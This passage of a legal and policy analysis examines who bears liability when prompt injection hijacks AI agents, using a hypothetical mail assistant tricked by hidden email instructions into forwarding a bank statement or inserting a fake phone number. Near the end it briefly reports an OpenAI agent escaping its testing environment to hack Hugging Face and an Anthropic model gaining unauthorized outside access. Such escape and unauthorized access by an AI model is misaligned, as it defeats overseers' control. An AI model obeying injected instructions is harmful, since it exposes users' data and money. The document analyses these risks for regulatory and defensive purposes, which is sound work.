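None of these clauses mentions an attacker, so it is arguable whether they cover actions that an attacker requested. Microsoft defines Copilot's Actions as tasks it carries out "on your behalf at your request", but the user of the mail assistant requested only a summary, and it was the thief who requested that the statement be forwarded. OpenAI's phrase "on your behalf" raises the same doubt.

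Anthropic's wording is harder to apply. Anthropic defines Actions as based on the user's inputs, but also warns that those inputs may include other people's content, and makes whoever provides that content responsible for it. If a stranger sends a hostile email to a mailbox the user has connected, a court could find that either of them provided the content. Vendors should either say plainly that users bear the cost of hijacked actions or exclude those actions from the clause.

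#### Help pages as duties

OpenAI's consumer terms require users to comply with "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies" the company makes available. Anthropic has a similar requirement for guidelines it posts. A help-page instruction to monitor an agent could therefore become a contractual duty, at least as the company interprets its terms.

The vendor's promises may not bind it in the same way. OpenAI's terms also state that they are the entire agreement about its services, so a user may struggle to enforce a reassurance on a help page as part of the contract. The reassurance could still support a claim that the company misled people.

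The terms can also contradict how the product is designed or sold. Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy, yet it made auto mode the default in Claude Code so that people wouldn't have to approve each action. Microsoft describes Copilot in its terms as "for entertainment purposes only", a phrase it planned to change, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes*. A vendor that sells an assistant for office work would have trouble persuading a judge that users should have treated it as entertainment.

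### Business terms

Businesses get somewhat more protection than consumers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spends $200,000 a year could recover up to $200,000, though not for lost profits or lost data. Anthropic also treats customer content as confidential and agrees to protect it with at least reasonable care, a promise the consumer terms don't contain. After a leak, a business could argue that Anthropic broke this promise, but the cap would still apply.

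Liability limits are much lower for experimental features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability for beta services at the lesser of $1,000 and a year's fees, so the same customer could recover at most $1,000. OpenAI's business terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, exclude all liability for beta services. Many agent features start as betas, when their security is least tested.

Microsoft makes business customers responsible for the design and use of any agent they build with its AI services. If a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, or cause physical or environmental damage, customers use the service at their own risk. They must also cover claims against Microsoft without limit, including claims that Microsoft was negligent.

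These terms matter to consumers too, because the mail assistant's vendor may license its model from one of these companies. If hijacked assistants cost users $900,000 in a year and the vendor has to pay, it could recover at most $200,000 from Anthropic under the contract above. The cap expressly applies to negligence and strict product liability, and Anthropic's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims. A small vendor could therefore owe its users far more than it can recover from the model's developer.

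### Telling users and making them pay

A vendor can warn users about a risk and still agree to cover the loss, as many banks do with card fraud. Loyal Agents found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all shifted risk to consumers without expressly accepting duties of loyalty to them, and that paying for a subscription made little difference. It also points out that a company building an agent on someone else's model can accept duties of its own.

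The mail assistant's vendor could add this to its terms:

> If the assistant sends a message without an approval that your settings require, we will repay your direct losses, up to $10,000 a year.

This covers only a limit that code enforces, so the vendor should rarely have to pay. It would also help the vendor's engineers justify a budget for testing the send function.

Covering the accepted risks would cost more, but perhaps not much. Suppose the assistant has a million users, one in 10,000 loses money to a hostile email each year, and the average loss is $9,000. The expected total is

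1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × $9,000 = $900,000

or 90 cents per user. Most people would presumably prefer to pay an extra 90 cents a year than face a small chance of losing $9,000. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing accident costs on whoever can most cheaply avoid them. For hidden text in email, that is usually the vendor, because the user never sees it.

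The vendor has reasons to limit repayment. Some users would invent losses, and some would be less careful if they expected to be repaid. A single malicious email may also cause losses for many users at once. The vendor could exclude users who let the assistant send mail to anyone without their approval, provided it disclosed the exclusion in the warning beside that setting.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

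Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law for products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The mail assistant's version 4.2 dates from November 2026, so it still falls under the old law, which does not mention software. This won't protect the vendor for long because, according to the Directive's recitals, a product that an update substantially modifies counts as newly released at the time of the update.

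Member states have until the same date to write the Directive into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a user generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company. But courts there must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the user may have a claim against the state. A vendor that sells across the EU therefore has to check each country's law.

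Liability under the Directive is strict. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the vendor was careless. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

#### When software is defective

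A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how the vendor presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, whether it can learn after release, and which cybersecurity requirements apply to its safety. A vendor that still controls the product through updates can also be liable for failing to supply one needed for safety.

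An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the vendor's liability to the injured person if a defect also contributed to the damage. This matters for prompt injection, where the vendor can always blame an attacker. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for example by switching on automatic sending after a clear warning.

Warnings have a limited effect on what people can expect. The recitals state that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The entry about distorted summaries might persuade a court that nobody was entitled to expect perfect answers. A similar entry about mailbox theft probably wouldn't help the manufacturer if a simple check in code could have prevented the theft.

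The vendor also can't use its terms to limit or exclude liability to the injured person, so the $100 caps would have no effect on a claim under the Directive. That protection doesn't extend to contracts between companies, so the model supplier's cap could still leave the mail assistant's vendor to pay most of the compensation.

#### Access to evidence

A user can rarely see why an agent did something. Under the Directive, a claimant whose facts and evidence make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. For the mail assistant, this might include logs of what the model read, the tests behind the published 1 percent rate and earlier reports of the same attack. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

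If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that the defect or link is likely. The vendor can rebut either presumption, and good records help it do so.

#### Leaked data alone

The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim, so a company whose client files leak has to rely on its contract or other law.

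A leak alone almost certainly doesn't count as damage under the Directive. Its recitals distinguish destroyed or corrupted data from leaked data, and state that privacy infringements and pure economic loss don't trigger liability by themselves. The thief copied the bank statement but left the original undamaged in the user's mailbox. Even the stolen $9,000 may be pure economic loss, although a lawyer could argue that money is property. The Directive overrides the caps in the terms, but it probably doesn't cover the most common harm from a hijacked mail assistant.

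The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is more useful here because it gives people a right to compensation for material and non-material damage when a company breaks its rules, including the duty to keep personal data reasonably secure. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of misuse can count as damage if the person proves it. A successful attack doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but the organization responsible for the data has to show that its measures were appropriate. A vendor whose product has no check between received mail and the send function would find that difficult.

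### Routes under US law

American product liability is mostly state law, and states disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

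In many states, a user who claims a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as an approval step before sending, would have reduced the risk. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, a warning doesn't replace a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. An accepted-risk entry is therefore a weak defense if a rival product already has the missing check.

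In a **failure-to-warn** claim, the user must show that the vendor didn't adequately warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would probably be an inadequate warning of deliberate theft. The user must also show that a better warning would have changed the outcome. Some states presume that people would have heeded a better warning, but the vendor could try to rebut this with evidence that users ignore warnings.

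**Negligence.** The user has to show that the vendor failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which asks whether the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

With the earlier figures, P × L is $900,000 a year. If an approval step costs $600,000 a year and prevents all of these losses, leaving it out is negligent. If users approve half of the hostile messages, the step prevents only $450,000 of losses, which is less than it costs, so it fails the test. The vendor would then need to compare it with a stronger measure, such as letting the assistant send only to approved addresses.

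Two doctrines make it hard to sue over data leaks. Many states' economic loss rule restricts negligence claims for purely financial harm, although Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed such a claim over stolen employee data in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court let people sue for damages over misleading credit reports sent to other companies, but not over those that stayed in TransUnion's files. A bank statement obtained by a thief is closer to the reports that were sent out.

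California law governs OpenAI's consumer terms, and it makes liability caps harder to avoid than in the EU. But California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract can't limit damages for willful injury. Leaving a known risk in a product isn't necessarily willful injury, so the ruling may help users only in extreme cases.

#### Deception and the Federal Trade Commission

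Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under long-standing FTC policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2020, the FTC announced a settlement with the video company Zoom, which it alleged had claimed to offer end-to-end encryption while providing weaker protection. The case would have been hard to bring if Zoom had described its encryption accurately.

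Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Injury from instructions hidden in email fits the "can't reasonably avoid" condition well. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, but many states have similar laws that let them sue. Arbitration clauses in the product's terms don't bind the FTC or state attorneys general.

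The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The subpoenas let the FTC compare what the companies published about their safeguards with what they knew internally, but a subpoena isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

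Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. These suits concern what the chatbot told people, not hijacked agents, but a ruling on what a company promises when it calls a product "safe" would matter to any vendor that uses the word.

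No court appears to have decided whether vulnerability to prompt injection is a design defect, what an adequate warning about it would include, or whether a user is responsible for an action that an attacker triggered. Predictions on these questions rely on analogies with older products and data breaches.

### The mail assistant's leak in both systems

In the table's scenario, the user has a version released in 2027 and is in an EU country that has adopted the Directive, and a hostile email got past the approval check. In the third row, the assistant can also delete mail.

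| What happened | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| A thief read the bank statement and did nothing else | Probably no claim under the Directive. The GDPR may provide compensation for proven distress | A weak private claim. A regulator could act if the vendor had promised that this couldn't happen |
| The thief took $9,000 | Doubtful under the Directive, better under the GDPR | A possible negligence claim, subject to the economic loss rule and the terms |
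| The email made the assistant delete private letters that had no backup | The Directive covers restoring the data and other resulting financial losses | Uncertain, because courts differ on whether data is property |
| A small company's client files leaked | No claim under the Directive. The company relies mainly on its contract | Mainly a contract claim, usually up to a year's fees |

The user's case is strongest on these facts because the vendor had promised that no message would leave without approval. If the user had instead turned on sending to anyone after reading a warning that a stranger could steal their mail, an EU court would still ask whether the product was defective, but it might reduce any compensation because the user was partly at fault. In the US, the warning would probably defeat the failure-to-warn and deception claims. The design claim would survive if the vendor could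 have blocked the theft at reasonable cost, although a court might assign the user some of the blame.

### Does writing a risk down invite lawsuits?

Company lawyers reasonably fear written admissions of danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), about a fatal fire in a Ford Pinto, the jury saw evidence that Ford's crash tests had revealed the fuel system's weakness and that repairs were cheap. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The mail assistant's entry could be used similarly, because it shows that the vendor knew of the attack, and its measured rate provides an estimate of P for the negligence formula.

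But Ford's customers hadn't seen those tests. An accepted-risk entry is public, so it proves both that the vendor knew about the risk and that it told people. If the vendor keeps the same test results internal, a court can usually order it to hand them over, and the user's lawyer can then argue that the company knew and stayed silent. The user then has a stronger case for failure to warn, deception and probably punitive damages than if the vendor had published the risk.

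Omitting prompt injection from the documented risks wouldn't show that a vendor was unaware of it. OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both published warnings about it, and a vendor with a bounty program has received reports directly. The EU Directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, though countries may withhold this defense in some cases. Because the defense depends on what was knowable, leaving the risk out of the documentation wouldn't preserve it.

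Under Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, a user generally can't use a safety measure the vendor took after the injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. A vendor can therefore add a missing warning after the first theft with less fear that it will be treated as an admission of fault. The rule doesn't cover an accepted-risk entry written before the theft. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court also refused to keep routine safety reviews confidential, partly because companies have good reasons to conduct them anyway.

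Scholars disagree about how openness affects litigation. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers who handle data breaches. They found that lawyers often discouraged written reports and recommendations because they feared these would end up in court, which left companies less able to learn from the breach. The interviews confirm that this fear changes behavior, but not that the reports would have caused companies to lose cases.

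The closest evidence on how disclosure affects the number of claims comes from hospitals that tell patients about medical errors. *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007) modeled the effect and concluded that disclosure would probably increase litigation, because many injured patients never learn that they have a claim. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan's health system, which disclosed errors and offered compensation when it was at fault. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, but the study had no control group, and the offers may have mattered more than the disclosure. The hospitals also disclosed injuries that had already happened, whereas an accepted-risk entry is written before any harm occurs.

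Studdert and colleagues' concern applies to the mail assistant. Some users who lose money will learn from the entry that the assistant caused the loss. A vendor may well receive more complaints because it documented the risk, but it will be better able to defend itself against each one. The entry probably lowers liability for failure to warn and deception. It offers little defense against a design claim, and it weakens the vendor's case if it shows that the vendor knew of a cheap fix and had no good reason to reject it.

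The vendor should record in the entry which alternatives it considered, what they would have cost and why it rejected them, because a court will ask about them. It should avoid using legal terms such as "defect" or "negligent" loosely in engineering notes. It also has to meet its own review dates, because an entry due for review on March 1, 2027 that nobody has opened by that December would help the user's lawyer more than an entry with no review date.

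## What the law requires vendors to disclose

In most of the world, vendors can choose whether to publish an accepted-risk entry. But from December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many software products to tell users about significant security risks, and will limit which risks they may leave in a product. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems and for developers of general-purpose models. State laws in California and New York apply to the largest developers but focus on catastrophic risks, and the main technical standards are voluntary.

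### Which products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is binding in every EU country. It covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially, even free of charge, if the product connects to a device or network. Coding agents that programmers download, such as Claude Code and Antigravity, appear to fall within it, as do AI browsers. Browsers are also on a list of "important" products, which face a stricter assessment before sale. The mail assistant browses the web too, but products are classified by their core function, so containing a browser doesn't put a product on that list.

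The EU Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover remotely hosted software, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of the guidance the European Commission published on July 27. The Act applies to software that users download, install or otherwise receive to operate on their side. An earlier draft of the guidance, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), had made this distinction less clear by referring to software that a company makes available "for download or remote access".

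A mail assistant that exists only as a website would therefore probably fall outside the Act, but other EU laws would still apply. The NIS 2 Directive requires medium-sized and larger cloud providers to manage security risks and report significant incidents to the authorities. Under the GDPR, the company responsible for leaked personal data usually has to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Neither law requires the vendor to tell users beforehand which attacks its assistant can't resist.

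If the vendor also offers a phone app, the app is a product under the Act, and some of the vendor's servers count as part of it. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the German security consultancy Schutzwerk, lists three conditions for counting remote processing as part of a product. The processing happens at a distance, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the maker developed the software or was responsible for its development. The server that runs the mail assistant's send function meets all three. The Act would therefore protect a user who has the app but not one who doesn't, even if both faced the same attack on the same assistant.

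A language model licensed from another company and running on that company's servers probably doesn't meet the third condition, but the mail assistant's vendor still has to address the risks the model brings. The European Commission's draft gives the example of intruders who break into a back-end system and send malicious commands to a product. The maker has to address this in the product itself, for instance by authenticating remote commands. By analogy, a vendor that can't retrain its supplier's model has to limit what a misled model can make the assistant do.

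The Act largely excludes free and open-source software that nobody monetizes, so volunteers who publish an agent such as OpenClaw are probably exempt. A company selling a paid version would have a manufacturer's duties. Companies that build open-source components into their products must also check those components and report any flaws they find to the maintainers. Under the draft guidance, they needn't report a flaw that arises only from how they integrated the component, though the Commission encourages them to tell the maintainers about surprising behavior. Many of the MCP flaws arose this way, so even under these rules the affected companies might not have reported them to the maintainers.

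### When the duties begin

The reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and most of the Act's other duties apply from December 11, 2027. If a product is already on the market by then, as version 4.2 of the mail assistant is, its vendor has only the reporting duties until it substantially modifies the product. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or changes the purpose for which the vendor assessed the product.

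Adding the ability to make phone calls would probably qualify. Schutzwerk notes that neither the version number nor the amount of changed code determines whether a change qualifies, and that even a persistent login may be significant if it exposes new access tokens. However, according to Orrick, modifying an older product doesn't require the maker to bring all of it into compliance.

### The threat model goes to the regulator

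Under the European Union's rules, makers must assess a product's security risks and keep that assessment up to date. They must consider the product's purpose, foreseeable use, operating environment, expected lifetime and the assets it should protect. The assessment must also show how they have met each applicable security requirement and justify leaving out any that don't apply. For the mail assistant, this assessment would amount to a threat model.

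Users have no right to see the assessment. The vendor must include it in the technical documentation, together with a description of the system's architecture, and keep these files for at least ten years. The national market surveillance authority can demand a copy. The vendor could therefore comply fully while keeping its boundary table confidential, including the row that lists the model's training as the only protection for the answer the user reads.

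### What Annex II gives users

Annex II of the Act lists the information that must accompany a product. It includes the product's purpose and security properties, instructions for secure use, a contact for reporting flaws, and the date when security support ends. That support must last at least five years unless people will use the product for a shorter time. To keep the assistant secure during that period, a vendor that licenses its model might have to replace the model and test the replacement.

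Item 5 is the closest equivalent to an accepted-risk entry. It requires the maker to describe any known or foreseeable circumstance, in normal use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to "significant cybersecurity risks". "AI can make mistakes" would probably not satisfy this because it doesn't describe a circumstance, as "Anyone who emails you can hide instructions in their message" does.

The word "significant" may let a vendor disclose less. The European Union defines a significant risk as one whose technical characteristics suggest a high likelihood of an incident that could have a severe negative impact. The mail assistant's vendor could argue that a 1 percent chance of a distorted summary isn't high. A user who expects many hostile emails could reasonably disagree. The definition doesn't specify whether to measure likelihood per attempt or over the product's life.

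Annex II doesn't require a measured success rate, an owner or a review date, even for a significant risk. The mail assistant's entry contains all three. The information must be clear and easy to understand, but the vendor can put it on a web page that few people visit rather than show it when a user connects a mailbox.

### Can a vendor accept a known exploitable vulnerability?

From December 2027, makers must place products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The European Union defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and considers it exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions. Susceptibility to prompt injection fits both definitions, since attacks like EchoLeak needed only an email and an ordinary question.

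The vendor couldn't easily claim ignorance either. Under the European Commission's draft, a vulnerability counts as known if it appears in a public database such as the CVE list, or if the maker learned of it from a researcher or its own tests. The mail assistant's accepted-risk entry would be written proof that the vendor knew about the vulnerability.

A vendor may leave some risk in a product, because the requirement applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". Without those qualifiers, it might keep every agent that reads strangers' messages off the EU market. The draft guidance describes the requirement as a risk-based obligation, under which the maker considers how severe and exploitable a vulnerability is and whether the product can still go on sale securely. The Commission also acknowledges that nobody can eliminate security risk entirely.

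Under the draft guidance, a vendor's risk tolerance, commercial strategy and costs are irrelevant to whether its product meets the requirements. The Act also "does not provide for the transfer of cybersecurity risk" to users. Instructions can inform users of a remaining risk but can't make up for a poor design. Orrick and Schutzwerk describe a similar approach in the final guidance. In Schutzwerk's example, a note telling customers to use a product only in trusted networks doesn't replace a login on its control interface. Snowflake's statement that defending against injection is "your responsibility" would presumably do little by itself to show compliance, although the product's approval prompts and scanners might help.

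Whether the mail assistant's vendor can accept an injection risk should therefore depend on what the injection can do. If a hostile email can make the assistant send a bank statement without approval, the harm is severe, anyone can attempt the attack, and a check in the send function would stop it. The vendor shouldn't be able to make the product lawful to sell by listing that theft as an accepted risk.

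Accepting the risk of a distorted summary is easier to defend, because the vendor can't make the model immune. It can still reduce the harm, for example by using code to display the original sender beside any phone number in a summary, so that a supposed bank number from a stranger would look suspicious. The vendor has a reasonable case for accepting the remaining risk if it has taken such measures and testing shows that the risk is small, but not if it skipped them only because they were expensive.

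Automatic sending to anyone is the hardest case because the user turned it on after reading a clear warning. The setting is off by default, which fits the Act's requirement for a secure default configuration. But the vendor can foresee that people will turn it on, and their consent doesn't stop a stranger's email from reaching the send function. A vendor selling in the EU should be ready to remove the option or add another check in code. Automatic sending only to approved addresses would be much easier to justify.

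Unlike the American negligence test, the draft guidance gives no weight to a precaution's cost. For each safeguard it rejected, the vendor has to show that the product is secure enough without it. If the vendor can't, it may have to change the product's features or intended purpose.

A strict regulator might reject this case-by-case approach and treat the model's susceptibility to injection as a forbidden vulnerability, however well the product contains it. That reading would make the risk assessment almost pointless for agents. A vendor might instead argue that the susceptibility is expected behavior and so not a vulnerability, but this argument is weak because the definition has no exception for documented behavior.

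For AI products, the Commission has left the relationship between the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act to possible later guidance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the Commission's guidance isn't binding, but that authorities are expected to look to it for a consistent reading of the rules. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide, no harmonised standard had official recognition under the Cyber Resilience Act as of 27 July 2026. Makers who follow a recognised standard would be presumed to comply.

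Under the draft, a software version enters the market when its maker first offers it, and later downloads of the same version share that date. If a researcher finds a new attack a month after release, the ban on shipping known vulnerabilities doesn't apply to copies downloaded afterwards, but the vendor must still deal with the flaw without delay. A substantially modified version gets a new market date, so the ban then covers that attack. Vendors should therefore review every accepted risk and known issue before a major release. Google's launch of Antigravity would be difficult to defend under these rules, because the product came with a warning about data exfiltration and a known-issues page followed within days.

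### Reporting attacks that have happened

Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared online platform.

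| Deadline | What the maker sends |
|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of becoming aware | An early warning |
| Within 72 hours of becoming aware | A description of the problem and any measures taken |
| 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | A final report on an exploited vulnerability |
| One month after the 72-hour notification | A final report on a severe incident |

The 24 hours start once an initial assessment makes the maker reasonably certain that a vulnerability has been exploited, so a rumor is not enough. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform doesn't record when the maker became aware of the exploited vulnerability. The maker should therefore keep its own record of when and why it reached that conclusion.

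Schutzwerk notes that a published exploit alone isn't active exploitation, so a researcher's demonstration of the bank statement theft wouldn't trigger a report. If a thief used the same attack on a customer, the vendor would have to report it. Because the definition of active exploitation doesn't exclude accepted risks, a criminal who gets a false phone number into one summary may trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline, even if the vendor has warned users about that exact attack.

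The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so the deadline may never arrive if the vendor has accepted the risk and plans no further measures. The Act doesn't specify whether the vendor must file a new report if a second criminal exploits the same vulnerability. A cautious vendor would ask the national response team.

The vendor must also tell affected users and, where appropriate, all users what happened and any steps they can take. This duty applies only after an attack or severe incident, and it is the only one now in force under the Act that requires vendors to give security information directly to users. Under the European Commission's draft, vendors may limit technical details to the customers concerned if wider publication could help attackers.

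From December 2027, makers must also publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, including the affected product, the impact and the severity. They can wait until users have had a chance to install the fix. The silent change to the archive feature described earlier would be unlawful under this rule if it fixed a vulnerability in a covered product. Makers do not have to publish a complete list of unfixed vulnerabilities.

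A company that breaks the reporting rules or the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Micro and small enterprises don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### Instructions for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is also binding, but its product security rules apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI intended for certain sensitive purposes, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and some AI in regulated products. An ordinary mail assistant isn't high-risk, but a version sold to employers for ranking emailed job applications would be.

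Article 13 requires the provider to give instructions to the deployer, the business or other organization that uses the system. The instructions must describe the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, and the known and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce them. If hidden text in a résumé can move an applicant to the top of the ranking, the employer should learn this from the instructions. Article 13 gives the applicants who lose their places no right to those instructions.

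Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs or use by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article's list of attacks includes inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, though it doesn't name prompt injection. Providers have to state accuracy metrics in the instructions, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to state attack success rates, so a provider might try to describe its resistance to injection in words alone.

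These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). If the recruitment assistant also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, its Article 12 lets the assistant's maker satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's security rules and declaring that the product provides the required level of protection. The AI Act's robustness and accuracy requirements apply separately.

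### What model developers must document

Developers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties under Article 53 of the AI Act since August 2, 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market by then. The duties are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Different readers receive different documents:

| Reader | What the developer provides |
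|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, on request |
| Companies building products on the model | Information about its capabilities, limitations and integration |
| The public | A summary of the training content |

Open-source models are exempt from the requirements in the first two rows unless they pose a systemic risk, a category that covers the most powerful models. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also carry out adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and other attacks, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

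The mail assistant's vendor would be in the second row. It could reasonably argue that susceptibility to injection is a limitation it needs to understand, but the Act's minimum list for such companies covers items such as architecture, input formats and acceptable uses, and doesn't mention attack success rates. The vendor should ask for those rates in its contract with the supplier. The vendor's own users aren't entitled to the information, so the injection results in public system cards give them more than Article 53 requires.

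### The Commission's planned investigations

The first test of these rules may concern incidents inside AI companies. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October, citing Euronews, that the EU's AI Office had requested information from both companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

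In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

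Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

That exception may not help the Commission much. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and a test meant to stay inside a simulation doesn't fit that definition well. The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on sale, because the exemption for testing before sale wouldn't naturally apply. If the model was unreleased, the companies' position looks stronger.

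The mail assistant's users would learn little from either outcome. The companies' replies go to the regulator, and the questions Constantin reported concern how developers contain, evaluate and monitor models, not which risks a finished product leaves to its users. A ruling on the duty to assess risks could still matter to the assistant's vendor, because it might affect how much the vendor's model supplier tests and records.

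### Voluntary standards in Europe, Britain and the United States

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code is voluntary, and its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards organization, used it as the basis for a technical specification and then for a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, but a business customer can make it binding on a vendor by including it in their contract.

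The code comes closer to requiring an accepted-risk entry than most of the binding laws do. Under the code, developers who can't resolve a security threat should tell the organization operating the system, which should tell end users. The notice should describe the risk, its possible impact and what people can do about it. Unlike Annex II, the code doesn't limit this to "significant" risks. It also calls for threat modeling, a published vulnerability disclosure policy and guidance on a system's limitations and likely failures, but it doesn't require developers to publish an attack success rate.

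The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on ways to test and secure agents. In January 2025, its AI institute reported hijacking tests on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, and new attacks raised that rate to 81 percent. In a separate comparison, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. That model is now old, so these rates don't describe current agents.

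The same institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026 and started an initiative on agent standards the next month. NIST is also adapting its catalog of security controls to AI systems, including agents. Private companies don't have to follow this work unless a contract or a law requires it.

### What California and New York leave out

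California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines mainly by the computing power used to train them. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their assessments of those risks when they release a new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

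Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. If each victim of the mail assistant lost $9,000, the incident would have to affect more than 111,000 people to pass the financial threshold, and it would also have to involve one of the kinds of danger the law specifies. The law prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a false claim about mailbox security would fall under other laws.

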